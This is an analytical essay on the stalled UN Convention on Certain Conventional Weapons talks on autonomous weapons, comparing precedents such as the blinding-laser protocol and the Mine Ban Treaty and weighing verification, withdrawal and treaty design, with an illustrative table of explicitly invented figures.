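A month earlier, 163 states had voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. The ICRC, quoted by Anews, describes it as a call "to negotiate an instrument". That goes further than the 2025 resolution, in which the General Assembly asked the CCW parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". The UN has 193 members, so at most 30 did not vote for the new resolution, and more than 90 CCW parties must have voted for it. But Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, and an "instrument" can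 be voluntary, so a government could vote for the resolution and still oppose a treaty in Geneva.

Russia's delegate said in September that humanitarian law already applies in full to autonomous weapons, that there were no convincing arguments for extra restrictions, and that the weapons have advantages that could reduce harm. He wanted the GGE to remain "a forum for discussions".

The United States and Israel also opposed binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Diplomats told The Guardian that the American delegation, unlike Russia's, tried to find a statement everyone could accept. However, Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* reports that the United States wanted any negotiations to stretch over five years. China said in September that it supported developing rules for new technologies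 within the CCW and wanted a mandate acceptable to all. The Guardian lists China, Iran and Ukraine among the countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one. In 2021, Human Rights Watch recorded that China wanted to ban only the use of autonomous weapons, which would have left it free to build them.

Accounts of France's and Germany's positions conflict. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, another summary of The Guardian's report, lists them with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye as opposing a binding law and preferring a voluntary agreement, but it also says that European and NATO countries supported a new protocol or were open to one. Head Topics describes France as seeking a mix of binding and non-binding rules.

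France and Germany's own earlier papers are clearer. Both countries joined Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), which supported "the need to move towards negotiations within the CCW", according to a working paper published by the United Nations (2025). They were also among the 44 governments behind another working paper, which Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted that November. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye joined neither the statement nor the November paper. France and Germany therefore favoured negotiating, at least in 2025. But the chair's text, which the statement supported, left its own legal status open, so they could have joined the statement while still preferring a voluntary result.

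### What consensus prevents

Because the CCW decides by consensus, Russia alone could stop the other 127 parties from opening negotiations. Consensus also gives every government a reason to ask for changes, since the others cannot finish without its agreement. The parties last restricted a type of weapon in 1996, when they tightened their rules on mines. They also agreed a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions in 2003, so the Guardian's report that the CCW has not adopted a new law regulating weapons in 30 years is slightly overstated.

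The convention offers a way to start negotiations without consensus. Under Article 8, a majority of the 128 parties, or 65, can require the UN to convene a conference on a new protocol. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 in favour of negotiations in August. However, Article 8 also requires such a conference to adopt a protocol in the same way as governments adopted the convention, by consensus. Russia could therefore still block a protocol even if a majority opened the talks.

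Governments can also adopt a treaty outside the CCW. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference that worked by consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it a week later by 154 votes to three. This route stops a few governments from vetoing a treaty, but it can't force them to join.

### How a treaty reaches companies

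The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which prohibits anti-personnel mines, shows how a treaty can bind companies through national law. Article 9 requires each member to prevent and punish banned activities by people under its jurisdiction or on territory it controls, including through criminal penalties. Britain's Landmines Act 1998 sets a prison sentence of up to 14 years for making, selling or using an anti-personnel mine, and it also applies to British citizens and companies that do so abroad.

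Suppose Britain joined a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people and passed a similar act. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, would then commit a crime if it knowingly trained a model for such a weapon, whatever its contract with the customer said. The ban would not cover American staff at its parent company in California unless the United States also joined the treaty. It would apply to the British army, even if the army wrote its own software or downloaded an open model.

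A weapons treaty's effect on companies depends on which acts it prohibits. The Mine Ban Treaty forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use mines, or to "assist" anyone else to do so. A treaty that prohibited only use, as China once proposed for autonomous weapons, would not require members to stop companies from building them for export. But a ban on assistance would be hard to apply to general-purpose AI, because a company that sells a model for summarising reports may not know that a customer has connected it to a drone. Legislators would have to decide what a supplier must ask its military customers and when it should refuse a sale.

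A treaty can influence companies in countries that have not joined. Textron, the last American maker of cluster bombs, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, although the United States had not joined the 2008 treaty banning them. The company cited falling orders and political difficulty in getting sales approved, so the treaty was probably only part of the reason.

### Blinding lasers: a ban before armies depended on the weapon

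In October 1995 the CCW parties agreed a protocol banning laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Sweden and Switzerland had raised the issue in 1986, and the ICRC then held expert meetings on the technology and the injuries it would cause. By 1995 the weapons were close to deployment. A Chinese company was advertising a portable laser that could damage eyes from a few kilometres away, and the US Army was developing its own. In September 1995, a few weeks before the protocol, the Pentagon announced a policy against lasers designed to blind people, and the army cancelled its programme soon afterwards.

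The United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Israel have joined the protocol, so consensus can produce a ban that includes the major powers. No army is known to have used such weapons on a large scale since.

However, governments gave up very little, because armies could do almost everything they wanted with lasers without designing them to blind. The protocol allows lasers that guide bombs, measure distances, dazzle people temporarily or destroy an enemy's optical equipment, even if they blind someone by accident. There may be few blinding weapons since 1995 as much because they have limited use as because of the protocol.

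Autonomous weapons are more useful to armies than blinding lasers, and ships have relied on automatic guns for decades. A general ban would come too late and require armies to give up too much. The laser ban is a better precedent for a narrow rule, such as the ICRC's proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people. Drones that choose their own targets do not yet seem to be widely used, even in Ukraine, where jamming gives both armies a strong reason to want them. A rule agreed in 2028 might still come before most armies depend on these drones, but agreement would be much harder by the mid-2030s if armies had built whole units around them.

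### Landmines: a ban without the major powers

Mines were already in the ground in dozens of countries when governments tried to restrict them. Governments tightened the CCW's rules in 1996 but still allowed anti-personnel mines, which disappointed those that wanted a ban. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited those governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a treaty banning the mines. They negotiated outside the CCW, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, and 122 states signed the treaty 14 months after his invitation. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch had examples like this in mind when she told The Guardian that governments can agree a treaty in 15 months.

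The United States took part in the final negotiations but refused to sign because the other countries would not allow exceptions for Korea and for some US anti-tank systems. Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and South Korea also did not join. Diplomats quoted in Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021) argued that a ban on autonomous weapons would be of little use without the countries that make them.

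The Mine Ban Treaty's record suggests they were too pessimistic. Its members have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and legal exports have almost stopped. Although the United States had not joined, it hardly used anti-personnel mines for three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* describes the treaty as a possible model for autonomous weapons, in which willing states agree first and then put pressure on the rest.

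But that pressure did not stop Russia from laying large numbers of mines in Ukraine after its 2022 invasion. The United States gave Ukraine anti-personnel mines in 2024 even though Ukraine belonged to the treaty. A country that wants to use a weapon in a major war can apparently withstand a good deal of disapproval.

### Leaving a treaty

Russia's invasion also led five members to leave the Mine Ban Treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania withdrew on 27 December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia, and their governments argued that they should not give up a weapon that Russia would use against them. About 160 states remain in the treaty.

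The treaty slowed their departure by requiring six months' notice. If a state is at war when the six months end, its withdrawal does not take effect until the war is over. Ukraine, which could not leave because it was at war, told the UN in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty's operation. Other members objected that the treaty does not allow suspension, but they could not make Ukraine comply.

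Even so, no European member left the Mine Ban Treaty for more than 25 years. Leaving took public debate, parliamentary votes and a formal notice, while Google only had to edit its AI principles to drop its pledge on weapons. Notice also gives neighbours time to react, but it would give them less warning of autonomous software than of mines. Finland had destroyed its mines and had to make or buy new ones. A state leaving a treaty on autonomous weapons might turn thousands of remotely piloted drones into autonomous ones with an update that its programmers had written in secret. A longer notice period would not help much, so members would need a way to discover such preparations before a state left.

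### Does existing law already cover these weapons?

Russia is right that the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to autonomous weapons without a new treaty, but governments disagree about what those duties require of the people who use such weapons. In September, for example, Norway and Singapore disagreed over whether the law requires a commander to be able to act on a fresh judgement during an attack. Austria's delegate warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" if governments do not settle such questions together. Blinding lasers raised a similar problem. Humanitarian law already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, but governments disagreed over whether permanent blindness counted, and the protocol gave a definite answer.

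This reply supports a treaty only if the treaty's text resolves the disagreements. A framework protocol that restated the existing duties would leave the positions of Norway and Singapore unchanged. Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a philanthropic fund, suspected that the November draft was meant to keep the talks trapped in the CCW for years.

### Checking a limit that exists only in software

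An inspector can count mines and watch soldiers destroy them. But two drones can look identical when only one of them waits for a pilot to approve its target. An army can also show an inspector one version of the software and install another the next day. A state could reasonably fear that its enemy would cheat this way, and few armies would let foreigners read their code to prevent it.

One reply is that weapons treaties can be useful without inspections. The blinding-laser protocol, for example, has no inspection system. Countries that join a treaty can still collect evidence from the battlefield, as Ukrainian investigators did when they found no antenna in the wreckage of the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia.

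The chance of finding such evidence rises with the number of attacks. Suppose investigators have an independent 1% chance of proving a violation from the wreckage of each banned attack. An army that makes 50 attacks then has about a 40% chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). After 300 attacks, the chance is 95%. Small or secret programmes could escape detection, but an army could hardly use thousands of banned drones for a year without anyone finding out.

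Armies could also keep records that they can't secretly alter later. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that a state record each attack and calculate a "hash" from the record. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone edits the record even slightly. The state would deposit the code with an international body and keep the record secret. If investigators later asked about a strike on a bus, the state would show them the video and the operator's commands, and they would check that the record still produced the same code.

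This would prove that nobody had changed the record since the deposit, but not that the record was accurate when deposited. It would also not help with attacks the army never recorded. The treaty could make a missing record a violation in itself, so that a state could not escape blame by saying the data had been lost.

Some limits are easier to check because they depend on hardware. A battery that lasts 20 minutes limits how long a drone can search, whatever its software does, and a drone with one warhead can attack only once. Negotiators could allow weapons with such limits more autonomy.

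### Would cheaters win?

An army that obeys the rule may lose soldiers or territory to an enemy that secretly breaks it. The withdrawals from the mine ban treaty show how seriously governments take this danger, even when the enemy never joined it.

CCW protocols partly address the problem of states that do not join. Under Article 7 of the convention, when one side in a war has not joined a protocol, the states that have joined are bound by it only in their relations with each other, unless the outsider agrees to apply it. If Russia had not joined, a member at war with it would not have to follow the protocol's additional rules, though it would still have to obey customary humanitarian law. The Mine Ban Treaty is stricter, because its members promised never to use mines "under any circumstances". A country on Russia's border would probably find the CCW rule much easier to accept and have less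 reason to leave.

A member that cheats is a harder case, because the general law of treaties does not let a state abandon humanitarian protections in response. The best reply is that a well-written rule should give a cheater only a small advantage. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would leave armies free to use automatic defences against missiles and drones. To stop an enemy's illegal drones, an army needs interceptors, which the rule would allow, rather than drones that hunt soldiers. Pilots could also keep using lock-on guidance after choosing a target, and that guidance seems to provide much of the benefit that armies in Ukraine want from AI.

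The reply is weaker if full autonomy lets a cheater launch far more drones than the other side's pilots can supervise, because interceptors might not be enough. Members would want to review the rule every few years in case an army became able to do this.

### Armed groups

Armed groups do not sign treaties, and some already modify commercial drones to drop explosives. Before the conference, the UN human rights office warned that unless governments prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, such groups and criminals could get these weapons more easily.

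A treaty would mainly restrict the supply of these weapons. Members would have to stop their armies and companies from giving or selling them to anyone, and the police could arrest someone for building one before he used it. The mine ban has made factory-made mines harder to buy, but armed groups have responded by making their own. They would probably do the same with drones, since hobby parts and free recognition software are easy to get. More than 50 armed groups have promised the Swiss organisation Geneva Call not to use anti-personnel mines, usually because they wanted recognition or local support. Groups that attack civilians on purpose are unlikely to make such promises.

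None of this is a good reason for governments to keep the weapons. Every country prohibits murder even though some people still commit it, and an armed group might steal a better drone from an army's stockpile than it could build.

### A strong treaty, a broad treaty, or both

Treaty supporters may have to choose between a strong treaty without the major powers and a broad but weaker one that includes them. The effect of each depends on how many weapons its members have and how well its rules work. The table compares some possibilities, using only invented figures. It assumes that members of the strong treaty make 20% of the world's autonomous attacks and members of the broad treaty make 90%.

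| Treaty | Share of attacks covered | Wrongful attacks prevented among members | Prevented worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, without major powers | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Broad, repeats existing law | 90% | 2% | 2% |
| Broad, with time limits and records | 90% | 30% | 27% |
| Both the strong treaty and the broad one with time limits and records | 20% and a further 70% | 80% and 30% | 37% |

With these figures, the broad treaty prevents more wrongful attacks than the strong one if it prevents more than about 18% of its members' wrongful attacks. If the strong treaty also led countries outside it to avoid 10% of their wrongful attacks, it would prevent 24% of such attacks worldwide, and the broad treaty would have to prevent about 27% among its members to match it. A protocol that only repeated existing law would prevent far less than 18%.

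The CCW's mine rules of 1996 suggest that a broad treaty can contain more than general principles. If an army scatters anti-personnel mines from aircraft or artillery, at least 90% must destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup mechanism must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and South Korea have all joined these rules, although none joined the full ban. Some needed years to comply, and Russia's conduct in Ukraine shows that joining does not guarantee compliance. But governments that rejected a ban accepted numerical limits on how long a weapon may stay active, and a rule on search times for loitering munitions would set a similar limit.

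Governments can also have both kinds of treaty, as they do for mines. The five countries that left the Mine Ban Treaty are still parties to the CCW's rules, so they must still record where they lay mines and protect civilians from them. In the table's example, if half of the strong treaty's members, by number of attacks, left it but stayed in the broad one, the share of wrongful attacks prevented worldwide would fall from 37% to 32%. With only the strong treaty, it would fall from 16% to 8%.

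Russia told the September meeting that discussing autonomous weapons in other forums would be counterproductive, and a separate treaty might give Russia an excuse to obstruct the GGE further. But supporters of a ban would lose two years if they waited until 2028 to find out whether Russia will accept binding rules. They could start drafting a stricter treaty in 2027 while pressing the GGE to include time limits, records and a means of stopping an attack in its text. Governments that want a treaty could then sign the stricter one even if the GGE produced only a voluntary document.
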